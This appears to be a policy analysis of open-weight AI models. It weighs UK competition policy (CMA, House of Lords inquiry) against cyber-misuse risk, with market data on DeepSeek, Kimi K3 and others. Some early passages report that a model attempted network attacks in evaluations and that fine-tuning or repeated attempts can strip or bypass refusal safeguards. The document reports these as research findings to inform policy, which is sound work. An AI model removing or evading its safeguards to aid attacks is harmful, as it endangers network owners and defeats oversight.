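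The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so these results compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal may find a weaker model more useful if stronger ones refuse to help.

AISI described the gap as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The gap also gives the companies that own those models a head start. Shortening it benefits those companies' customers but leaves anyone responsible for an old computer network with less time to fix its weaknesses.

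The most capable models have also improved since July. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest network test, which contained no planted flaw. The earlier estimates don't show how long open models will take to match that result.

### Evidence of misuse

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. They also estimated the risk as low partly because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Both points look weaker in late 2026.

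In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyberattacks, has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold API access. It added that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

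This is evidence of marginal risk, in that attackers can do familiar things faster, more cheaply and more persistently. A company that a criminal gang would once have ignored may become worth attacking when the attempt costs a few dollars. At advertised prices, AISI's longest network runs cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the illegal resellers show that some attackers also reach models through APIs, so withholding weights would close only one route.

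Defenders have not been able to use AI as freely as attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that this imbalance would probably lead to more attacks. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June and that attacks had not yet risen to match. Defenders were evidently using some of the time they had to prepare, although a patch protects only the organisations that install it.

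### Safeguards that might survive a release

If developers could build safeguards that outsiders couldn't remove, they would have less reason to withhold the weights. In 2023 Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable method. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) describes some progress.

Developers add most safeguards after the main training, by teaching a model that has already learned dangerous material not to help with it. Outsiders can undo this quickly and cheaply. Developers can instead remove the material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering the data could be more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later, without much loss of performance.

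For competition, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more attractive than keeping a model closed. A furniture shop's AI assistant doesn't need information about dangerous viruses, so the shop and most other businesses would lose nothing. Filtering is likely to work less well for cyberattacks, because the knowledge an attacker needs overlaps with ordinary programming and with defence. Filtering a large part of the web is also expensive, and filters make mistakes.

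AISI's technical staff rated data filtering and full-access audits among the most important techniques, but warned that none could guarantee safety. A full-access audit tests what a model can do after someone has deliberately altered it, as others can do once the weights are public. In July 2026, AISI still found that people with access to the weights could often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Closed models can also fail. The *International AI Safety Report* update found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

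### A six-month delay

A hypothetical case shows how the two tests work together. A developer that normally publishes its weights has trained a model that matches the closed models of five months ago and is clearly better than any open one. In evaluations, the model sometimes breaks into a small, poorly defended company network. The developer can publish the weights now or in six months.

Seger and colleagues would ask whether an altered copy could cause serious harm and whether the developer could achieve its aims another way. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how many break-ins the release would add to those criminals could already carry out. Neither test puts a value on the delay, so the rest of the example uses invented figures.

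The furniture shop example can be used to estimate the cost to customers. The shop would pay up to $11 per million tokens for a closed model that was better than the old open one. A new open model that matched the closed model's quality and cost the same to run as the old one would lower that limit to $8. At 1 billion tokens a month, a six-month delay in releasing the new open model could cost the shop $18,000, or $36 million across 2,000 similar businesses. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the supplier charges as much as it can and that switching is free. The supplier receives the extra money, so the loss is more to customers than to the economy as a whole.

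To estimate how a six-month delay would benefit defenders, suppose that 1,000 organisations have weaknesses the model could exploit, and that 10% of those still exposed fix the problem each month. After six months, 531 remain exposed. Suppose also that the release leads to an extra break-in at 5% of the organisations exposed on the release date, and that each break-in costs $1 million. Immediate release would cause 50 break-ins and delayed release about 27, so the delay would prevent about $23 million of losses.

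| Assumption | Cost of the delay to customers | Losses the delay prevents |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $36 million | $23 million |
| The developer sells the model through an API at $9 per million tokens while it waits | $12 million | $23 million |
| Only 2% of exposed organisations fix the problem each month | $36 million | $6 million |
| Criminals could have carried out nine in ten of the extra break-ins anyway | $36 million | $2 million |
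| Another developer publishes an equally good model after two months | $12 million | $10 million |

Selling access through an API strengthens the case for withholding the weights if the API's safeguards hold, because customers get a cheaper alternative while the weights stay private. It doesn't help a start-up that needs to alter the weights or wants to be independent of the developer. That start-up still has to wait six months for the model, and by then the closed models will have improved again.

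If another developer releases a comparable model, withholding weights deprives customers of less and does less to hinder criminals, because both groups can use the substitute. A country that persuades only its own developers to wait may change very little except who supplies the open models.

The risk of extreme harm can outweigh all these figures. If immediate publication also carries a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected loss is $100 million. If waiting reduces that loss by the same proportion as it reduces the break-ins, the delay is worth another $47 million, which makes it clearly worthwhile under the starting assumptions. If the chance is one in 100,000, the extra benefit is less than $500,000 and the result doesn't change. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to tell these cases apart, so people who agree about the ordinary evidence can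 still disagree about a release.

Unlike a single delay, a permanent rule would also give defenders more time with each generation of models, and the leading firms would always have a longer head start. If every open developer had to wait six months, AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months would grow to between 10 and 13 months.

AISI can help with some of the missing facts by testing whether a new model does anything that existing open models can't, and the NCSC can see how quickly organisations repair their systems. A competition authority should estimate how many customers would switch to the new model and how much they would save. Kapoor and colleagues asked competition regulators to measure this, and named the CMA as one that had begun.

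## The House of Lords inquiry and the CMA's answer on safety

The CMA had left most questions of AI safety to others. In 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, began examining some of them. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), appeared on 2 February, about ten weeks before the CMA's update. The committee had heard from 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. It can't make law, but the government normally replies to its recommendations.

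### Evidence from people with something to gain

Microsoft and Google told the committee that they generally supported open technology but thought powerful open models needed more guardrails. Google DeepMind added that once a model is openly available, people can get around any safeguards and nobody can reverse its spread. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they would gain if the government restricted open ones. But Kapoor and colleagues, who were much friendlier to open release, also accepted that developers can't recall published weights.

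The case for openness came partly from OpenUK, which represents British businesses and developers working with open technology and had partnered with Meta on the release of Llama 2. OpenUK argued in its *written evidence (LLM0115)* that open models would let new firms enter the market and free customers from dependence on large suppliers. It thought the risks were largely the same as for closed models, because bad actors can generally get hold of new technology anyway. Its main example was the leak of Meta's first LLaMA.

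The example is weaker than OpenUK suggested. LLaMA leaked after Meta had shared it with researchers, so the leak doesn't show that criminals could have obtained weights that Meta had kept to itself. (The committee did think this possible, since hackers, spies or disgruntled employees might steal a closed model.)

OpenUK was more convincing about definitions. It compared a single rule for everything called "open source" to a single rule for lorries, cars and bicycles. Under the established definition of open-source software, anyone may use the code for any purpose, so Falcon qualified but Llama 2 did not, because its licence restricted commercial use. OpenUK suggested that a model's benefits and liabilities might vary with how open it was. This could work well for competition policy but much less well for safety, because the licence hardly affects how safe a model is.

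The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, took a position in between. Its researchers expected open models to encourage innovation and wanted the government to keep compliance costs down for small and medium-sized firms. They also warned that criminals could use language models for fraud, attack planning and disinformation. For models already in use, they emphasised measures such as monitoring. But a developer that has published its weights can't monitor private copies, so this advice suits closed models better.

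The institute also suggested that the government track large purchases of AI chips and arrange for leading developers to share information about their models. Officials might then learn of a big training run before the developer released the model, but they would be unlikely to notice someone fine-tuning a downloaded model on a few rented chips.

### Regulatory capture

The committee was particularly worried about regulatory capture, in which rules meant to serve the public end up serving the companies they regulate. Companies can cause this by lobbying, but it can also happen without any bad intent, when officials lack technical knowledge and rely on a small group of industry experts to tell them which rules are sensible.

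Safety rules can give large companies an advantage over smaller rivals because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose every developer must pay £2 million to test a new model. A company with £1 billion in annual revenue spends 0.2% of it on the test, while a start-up with £10 million spends 20%. A large company might therefore support the rule because it believes in it, because the rule would hurt smaller rivals, or for both reasons. An open developer also can't easily recover the cost from people who download its model for free.

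Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned the committee against "a government-protected cartel" justified by speculative claims about AI risk. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it had its own reasons to oppose rules that could create one. The committee recognised that open and closed developers were both seeking rules that suited them. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led one industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed another, the AI Alliance.

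The committee concluded that the risk of capture was "real and growing", but in its discussion it gave no example of a British rule that companies had already shaped in this way. It looked at the position of Ian Hogarth, who invested in AI companies and whom the government had chosen to lead its work on AI safety. It found no suggestion of a link between his investments and later policy changes, but wanted officials in such posts to confirm publicly within six months that they had dealt with any conflicts of interest.

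It also recommended that the government measure how new policies and standards affect competition, train its officials better, invite outsiders to criticise its plans and consult on proposed technical standards. These modest steps would be useful whichever group of companies was lobbying harder.

### Competition as an explicit aim

The committee's main recommendation on the market was that the government should make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which released open models, had asked for a similar aim covering "open innovation and competition". The committee recommended only competition and said this did not mean favouring open models over closed ones, or the reverse. However, it wanted the government to avoid rules that would stifle providers of low-risk open models.

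The committee quoted the CMA's view that a good market would have both open and closed models at the frontier, and asked the government to work with the CMA to keep competition under review. It also thought open models suited the British economy. The UK had about 3,170 AI companies, including British offices of US firms, and 88% of them were small or very small. Few could expect to train a leading model, but many might build products on models made by others.

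### What to do about a dangerous release

The committee did not think safety concerns were merely a cover for commercial interests. It expected language models to make existing crimes easier and cheaper in the near term. It thought a catastrophe, such as one that killed more than 1,000 people in the UK, was unlikely within three years but possible, especially as open models became more capable and widespread. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that he would be very much in favour of open models if they could be frozen at their current level, but he worried about what criminals would do with the next generation.

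The committee thought a complete ban on highly capable open models would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. It asked the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) to find ways of tracking models after release and to review whether developers could safely publish the weights, code and training data of some types of model.

The committee also found that no one had clear legal powers to make a developer follow the government's safety advice before releasing a model, or to order websites to remove a dangerous one. Camrose suggested the developer might be breaking some existing rule, but the committee found few ways to act on that.

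The House of Lords committee recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. The government would have powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a release, recall a model or order a website to take it down. The committee said the tests should not create undue barriers to entering the market, particularly for developers of open models.

A recall or take-down order would not reach copies of an open model that people had already downloaded, so the power to suspend a release matters most for open models. But it works only if somebody tests the model before release. Even then, a British order might not stop a foreign company from publishing the weights abroad.

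The committee left it to AISI to define a high-risk model, working with industry, regulators and civil society. It considered size, computing power, cost and capability, and thought capability was probably the best measure but the hardest to apply. A threshold based on cost would be simple but could miss a dangerous model that someone had made cheaply by fine-tuning an open one.

The committee's recommendations were also somewhat in tension. It opposed extensive new legislation aimed only at language models, because the technology was too new and a bad law could stifle innovation. But a power to stop a company from releasing its product would almost certainly need a basis in law. A short act limited to the most capable models might have satisfied both concerns, though the committee did not draft one.

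### The government looks for a balance

The UK government set out its general position the same month in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the consultation on the 2023 White Paper. It wanted competitive AI markets in which a few firms did not entrench their power, and expected the digital markets bill to give the CMA more tools to achieve this. It also began to examine whether developers of highly capable general-purpose models should have new legal responsibilities.

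Steptoe's *UK Articulates Pro-Innovation Approach to AI* quotes the government's judgement that open release of models had "overall, been beneficial for innovation, transparency, and accountability". The government also saw growing agreement on the need to explore testing the most powerful models before release, including those that developers might release openly. According to Cooley's *UK Government Sets Out Approach to AI Regulation*, the results could affect how a developer released a model and what precautions it took first. A developer might therefore delay or restrict a release, but the government did not say what results would justify doing so.

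Donelan (2024), then the science and technology secretary, sent the government's reply to the committee on 17 April, the day after the CMA published its technical report. She sent a further letter on 16 May. The reply and the letter gave the committee part of what it wanted.

| What the committee recommended | How the government answered |
|---|---|
| Make competition an explicit aim of AI policy | It already had competition in digital markets as a core objective, and the CMA would soon have new powers |
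| Strengthen protection against regulatory capture | AISI's research staff had to declare conflicts of interest, and the government was hiring more experts of its own |
| Require tests of high-risk models, with powers to stop or recall a release | Some binding measures would eventually be necessary, but it was too early to legislate |
| Ask the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to review liability | The government was already consulting legal experts |

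The government agreed that open models helped competition and innovation, but said there was "a balance to strike" for the most powerful ones. It promised to design any future rules to do as little damage as possible to valuable open development. It did not take up the proposed powers to suspend or recall a model.

The committee's chair, Stowell (2024), welcomed the promise on open development but repeated the request for an explicit competition aim. She wanted officials to consider competition whenever they designed or reviewed a policy or standard. The answer on regulatory capture disappointed her, because a declaration of interests does little about officials' growing reliance on outside expertise.

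In the May letter, Donelan (2024) said the government would promote open-source AI "where it is safe to do so". That condition leaves open who decides whether a release is safe, and on what evidence. Donelan said AISI's expertise would inform the government's approach, but AISI would not act as a regulator. It could examine open models, but developers still decided whether to publish them.

### How the CMA handled safety

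The CMA discussed the safety of open models only briefly in April 2024. In paragraphs 3.85 and 3.86 of its technical report, it set out two developers' views. One thought that users could remove the safeguards on an open model more easily, and that its developer could not monitor how they used it. The other thought that openness helped outsiders examine a model and find its faults.

Both could be right, since openness does more for the discovery of flaws than for their correction.

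The CMA said that both open and closed models carry risks, and did not side with either developer (paragraph 3.39 and, in its chapter on the final principles, paragraphs 4.7 to 4.9). It opposed rules that would disproportionately burden open models and warned against requirements that only the largest firms could meet. This was close to the Lords committee's concern about regulatory capture, although such requirements can favour large firms even when no company has lobbied for them.

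The warning was sensible and within the CMA's expertise. A competition authority can estimate how many developers could afford a test and whether a cheaper one would be enough. It might suggest that the government pay for the testing, or that small developers share facilities. In the hypothetical £2 million test, public funding would remove the start-up's disadvantage without making the test easier to pass.

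The CMA also argued for a diversity of suppliers because hospitals, banks and the armed forces might all come to use foundation models, and relying on a handful of suppliers would make the economy less resilient. If many organisations depend on one closed model, a single fault or outage can affect all of them. Open models reduce this risk only if organisations use different ones, since a flaw in a popular open model could spread just as widely.

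### Who answers for an open model

The CMA's accountability principle makes developers and deployers responsible for the parts of the supply chain they control. A developer chooses the training data, tests the model and knows most about its limits. A deployer, the business that puts the model into a product, decides what the product is for and deals with consumers.

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant wrongly tells a customer that a sofa is fire-resistant. The shop should have tested its assistant on questions like this. If the developer knew that the model often invented safety information and did not warn the shop, it should share the responsibility. But if the shop downloaded the weights and caused the fault by fine-tuning them badly, the shop is mostly to blame.

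Businesses told the Lords committee that responsibility was harder to divide in practice. Zoë Webster of the telecoms company BT feared that BT would be held responsible for a model without knowing how the developer had trained or tested it. Microsoft said that developers could not manage the risks of uses they knew little about. In its early findings, the government agreed with Webster that businesses might be "on the hook" for risks that arose during development, and thought that existing law made it hard to hold developers to account.

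Open models help with part of this problem and make another part worse. A deployer with the weights can test a model more thoroughly than it could through an API, although it can't learn from the weights alone what was in the training data. But if something goes wrong, the deployer may have nobody to claim against. OpenUK noted that almost all open-source licences exclude the developer's liability as far as the law allows.

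The principle is least useful when somebody downloads a model to commit a crime. A gang that uses one to break into computer networks does not have a deployer's customers, reputation or duty to explain its product's limits. The police can prosecute the gang if they find it, but that does not settle what the developer should have done.

The CMA's principle that developers answer for what they control is better read as covering the decision to publish a model's weights, so that a developer must answer for the risks it could reasonably have foreseen at the time. The principle is compatible with this reading but doesn't spell it out. If it covered only what happens after release, publishing the weights might seem to reduce a developer's responsibility, because the developer no longer controls the copies. That would be a strange result, since this loss of control is what makes a dangerous release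 hard to correct.

### What counts as proportionate

The CMA's objection to disproportionate burdens still allows stricter rules for some open models. A stricter test before publication could be proportionate for an open model with a high marginal risk, but a waste of money for one with almost none.

Telling these cases apart requires estimating the marginal risk of the release, the value of the competition it would bring, and how much a delay or restriction would change each. The CMA offered no method for this. It had no duty to, because judging a model's safety is outside its remit. It also lacked the staff. When the Lords committee asked regulators about their expertise, the CMA reported nine data scientists, three data engineers and 20 technologists, but no specialists in AI governance.

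The CMA could still have explained how its own findings should enter such a decision. In its April report, it asked for proportionate rules but did not say who would weigh its evidence on competition against AISI's evidence on danger. The Lords committee went further by proposing tests and powers to act on them, but it did not say how much danger should outweigh a given benefit to competition either.

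### Plans for a law

The Labour Party won the general election in July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation, the new government said it intended to place requirements on those developers but did not name an AI bill.

A law aimed at a handful of companies would spare most small open developers, which fits the CMA's advice. It would do less about capable models from other companies, or about altered copies of models the regulated companies had already released. Foreign developers with no business in Britain would be even harder to regulate.

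The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had put off a short bill that would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing, in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. By December 2026 Britain still had no law dedicated to AI. AISI had meanwhile tested at least one Chinese model, Kimi K3, before its planned release. This was progress, because the government had no testing agreements with Chinese companies in early 2024. But without a new law, AISI has no specific power to stop a developer from publishing a model that fails its tests.

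## DeepSeek and the open-weight models that followed

In 2023 and early 2024, the CMA argued that open models could restrain large firms. At the time, no open model matched the best closed ones, and the CMA had little data on how much customers used open models. Much better evidence appeared after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company affiliated with a hedge fund, published the weights of its R1 model.

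If open models restrain large firms, closed suppliers should charge less than they otherwise would, and customers should switch to open models or at least be able to. New firms should build on open weights, and the quality gap between open and closed models should be small enough for buyers to accept. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows a fairly small gap, many new firms and, since spring 2026, a great deal of switching. There is surprisingly little evidence on whether open models made any large firm cut its prices.

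### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, which keeps its running costs down. It scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. DeepSeek also allowed developers to train other models on R1's answers, whereas Meta had forbidden this with Llama 2's answers.

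The reported cost attracted as much attention as the model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives about $294,000 for the late stage of training that taught R1 to reason and $5.576 million for its base model. The larger figure is the price of renting chips for the training run and excludes earlier research, trial runs and salaries. Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost of GPT-4 at about $79 million and that of the largest Llama 3.1 model at $170 million, so DeepSeek's run looks very cheap even when only computing costs are compared. But most of DeepSeek's figures came from the company itself, and analysts later doubted them.

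Firms can download R1's weights for free, so what DeepSeek spent on them matters mainly for the supply of future models. If training a model near the frontier costs a few million dollars, many companies could afford to do it, but if the true cost is in the hundreds of millions, open models will keep coming from a few rich firms, as the CMA feared.

### What followed the release and what it caused

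Investors reacted within days. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025, apparently because investors took cheap training to mean that developers would need fewer chips. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, warns that companies were also reporting their earnings that week, so the fall does not measure the effect of R1 alone. Demand for AI chips did not decline over the next eighteen months.

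Large American developers also began to release more weights. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model in more than five years. Taboga regards such releases as partly a response to the Chinese models. The timing fits, but OpenAI may also have been responding to Meta. It did not open its best work, either. Two days later it launched GPT-5 without the weights, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, scores GPT-5 about nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b on its index of capability. (Nine points is slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.)

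Prices are harder to interpret. This table combines Taboga's figures with a later price for GPT-5 from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

| Model | Open or closed | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Closed | January 2025 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
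| OpenAI GPT-5 | Closed | November 2025 | $1.25 | $10.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | July 2026 | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | July 2026 | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | July 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 |

OpenAI's input price fell by more than 90% between o1-preview and GPT-5, which is consistent with the CMA's argument, but cheaper computing or competition from Google and Anthropic could also have caused the drop. By July 2026 OpenAI was charging four times as much for input to its newest model as it had for GPT-5, even though open models had improved a great deal since then. This increase is still compatible with the CMA's argument, because an open model limits how much extra a supplier can charge for a better one, and the newest model may have been further ahead of open models than GPT-5 was.

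*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) goes further and says that each major open release "triggers measurable price reductions" by closed competitors. New models appear every few weeks, so almost any price cut will come soon after some open release. A better test would compare closed models that a new open model matches with closed models that are well ahead of it. If the matched models became 30% cheaper over the next three months and the others 20% cheaper, the open release might explain the ten-point difference. Cheaper chips, which affect both groups, would more likely explain the rest.

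Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models hardly changed between May and September 2025. They thought cheap open models were probably keeping the prices of closed models down, but they could not rule out other explanations, including suppliers of closed models pricing low to drive out rivals.

Vercel, an American company whose gateway passes requests from business software to many models, reported in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that the average price its customers paid per token fell 13.6% in July 2026. The average would have stayed about the same if customers had kept using June's mix of models, so it fell because they chose cheaper models, not because suppliers cut the prices of existing ones. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average fell another 23.2%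 in August.

Some of those cheaper models were closed. In July, 85% of the extra tokens that OpenAI handled on the gateway went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. A large firm can therefore compete with open models by selling a small, cheap model without changing the price of its best one.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an open model can limit the prices of closed models even if nobody adopts it, so usage data may not show the effect. The argument is sound in theory, but it depends on customers being really willing to switch.

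### How much customers use open models

Nagle and Yue tested this with data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. They recorded daily token use and prices from May to September 2025 and matched them to the models' test scores. Open models handled about a fifth of the tokens but brought in only 4% of the revenue. Their average price, weighted by use, was $0.23 per million tokens, against $1.86 for closed models.

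Use of open models has grown since then. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter had reached 69% by July 2026, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on an investor's blog. On Vercel's gateway, their share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Gillin (2026) in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. However, they accounted for only 14% of estimated spending on the gateway that August, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*.

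| Platform | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter | July 2026 | 69% | No figure |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

In October heise online (2026) reported that the Vercel figure had passed 70%.

Open models' shares of tokens and spending differ so much because their tokens cost, on average, about an eighth as much as closed models' tokens in August. A business that moves all its work to an open model may then add almost nothing to the spending figures, so a small share of spending doesn't prove that open models have little effect. But a large share of tokens may come mostly from simple, cheap jobs.

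Both platforms attract customers who find it easy to switch. OpenRouter's users chose a service designed for trying different models, and Nagle and Yue estimated that it handled at most about 1% of the market. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. Vercel also counts only four Chinese developers' models as open, which leaves out Llama, Mistral's models and gpt-oss-120b. It values every request at list price.

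A few heavy users can also move these totals. Open models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens in June 2026, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used a broader sample, combining OpenRouter data with records of how firms used Microsoft's Azure cloud. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft or Amazon. More than half of the firms used a single model in any given month. Most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their work to one model, which looks more like experimenting than shopping around.

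Customers on Vercel's gateway switched models much more in July 2026. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Even there, most of the demand for Kimi K3 was additional work rather than work moved from another model.

Some large companies have moved existing work to open models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 relays a Financial Times report that the American telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year (*OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家*, 2026). AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so small differences in price add up. But in August 2026 a senior PwC engineer who advises many large businesses told Kulp that he did not yet see open models in use "at scale" (*Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, 2026).

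### Why cheaper models went unused

In 2025 many customers paid more for a closed model that scored worse than an open one. Qwen 235B, an open model from Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. After allowing for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. This is a correlation, and they did not claim that openness itself put customers off.

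The expense of running a model is one obstacle. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* puts the cost of renting eight chips for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at about $15,000 a month. At the $2.50 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in early 2025, the same money would buy 6 billion input tokens. A business that uses fewer than that a month would save nothing by running its own copy, even before paying staff to maintain the machines. The newest models are much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights would fill at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

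Most businesses therefore rent an open model from a hosting company, which solves the problem of hardware but leaves others. Nagle and Yue list several possible reasons for staying with a closed supplier:

- Its model may be safer or more reliable in ways that tests miss.
- The customer may have spent months adapting its instructions and software to that model.
- An established supplier is easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong.
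- Managers may not trust an unfamiliar host or a foreign model with company data.
- They may not know that a better and cheaper model exists.

Their data could not show which reasons mattered most, but the rise in use since then suggests that quality was a major one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that hardly anyone used R1 for commercially valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic so much money. In an agent task, the model carries out many steps by itself, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. On Vercel's gateway, open models' share of spending stayed below 4% while their use grew through the spring. That share then more than doubled in July, almost entirely because of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. A jump in spending just as more capable models arrived would be odd if customers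 had simply been unaware of cheap ones.

This also weakens Nagle and Yue's best-known estimate, that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. For each week, they identified the closed models that an open model beat on both price and test scores, and calculated how much would have been saved if everyone using those closed models had switched. They then applied the typical saving, 70.6% of spending on OpenRouter, to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion. The estimate depends on OpenRouter representing the whole market, test scores capturing what buyers want and switching being free. Nagle and Yue also point out that some customers could have saved money by moving to a cheaper closed model.

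They also ran the calculation in reverse. Without open models, their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for closed ones, or 1% to 3.5% of the market. This estimate of the benefit is very small, but it uses the closed prices of the time, so it leaves out any price rises closed suppliers would have made without open competitors. That is the effect the CMA had in mind.

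### New firms, and who earns the money

Open weights have brought new companies into the market. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 model developers at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, and most of the newcomers specialised in open models. The number of companies hosting models rose from 27 to 90.

There is less evidence on firms that build products by adapting open weights, because most studies leave out fine-tuned models. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, said in November 2026 that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' own altered models. At that rate, it would take Fireworks less than three days to match the 100 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled in 2025. This is one company's announcement and counts tokens rather than firms, but it suggests that the usual usage data miss much of the activity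 the CMA hoped for.

Some buyers also value independence from AI developers. An executive at SmartBear, a software company that was testing open models in August 2026, told Kulp that one attraction was avoiding the risk that an AI developer would launch a competing product.

Competition between hosts is good for customers. In September 2025, sixteen companies on OpenRouter offered DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek had built R1, and any of them could undercut the others. Only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

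Much of the money goes to the companies that own the computers and have the customers. Taboga argues that open models move profits along the supply chain instead of eliminating them. Share prices after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 are consistent with this. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of open models, lost 35% of its value in two days and MiniMax lost 17%, while Amazon fell 3% and Microsoft 0.5%. War news and a wider fall in chip shares also affected prices on those days. Investors seem to have thought that a good new open model would hurt sellers of similar models much more than it would hurt the large cloud companies.

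This complicates the CMA's argument, because Amazon and Microsoft can earn fees from hosting open models while also selling closed ones, so a customer may leave OpenAI's model and still pay Microsoft. Lambert notes that neither company seems to publish how much of its customers' use goes to open models. Customers can use specialist hosts instead, but large companies have begun to buy the services that connect this market. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion in August 2026, and in September Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face. Nvidia now owns the main library of open models and supplies most of the chips that run them, which is the kind of vertical integration that worried the CMA in 2024.

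*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* is more optimistic about concentration, concluding that the market is correcting itself and regulators have less need to act. It bases this on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for rented access to language models, which fell from 4,558 to 2,086. The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. Despite the large fall, the score is still above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines, and it doesn't measure who owns the computers.

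### Ordinary work and the hardest tasks

Open models now put real competitive pressure on closed models for ordinary business tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar measured ability, and that much of the demand was for models well below the frontier. Tinder's chief technology officer thinks today's leading models are already good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks. Once open models reach the same level, Tinder will have little reason to pay extra for most of its work, and the company has begun to send some of that work to open models. The software company DevRev told Gillin that open and frontier models were almost equally accurate on its test of office tasks, though DevRev designed the test.

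A supplier of closed models that doubled its price for sorting emails or answering routine questions would probably now lose a lot of business. This was much less certain in 2025, when customers could in theory have switched but seldom did.

The restraint from open models is weaker at the frontier. In July 2026 Anthropic received 65% of the spending through Vercel's gateway for 30% of the tokens. Its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other developers combined, up from 3.4 times in June. Part of the increase came from other developers' customers choosing cheaper models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic raised its prices. But a company under strong pressure from open models would struggle to keep that share of spending at such a premium, especially on a platform where customers can easily switch developers.

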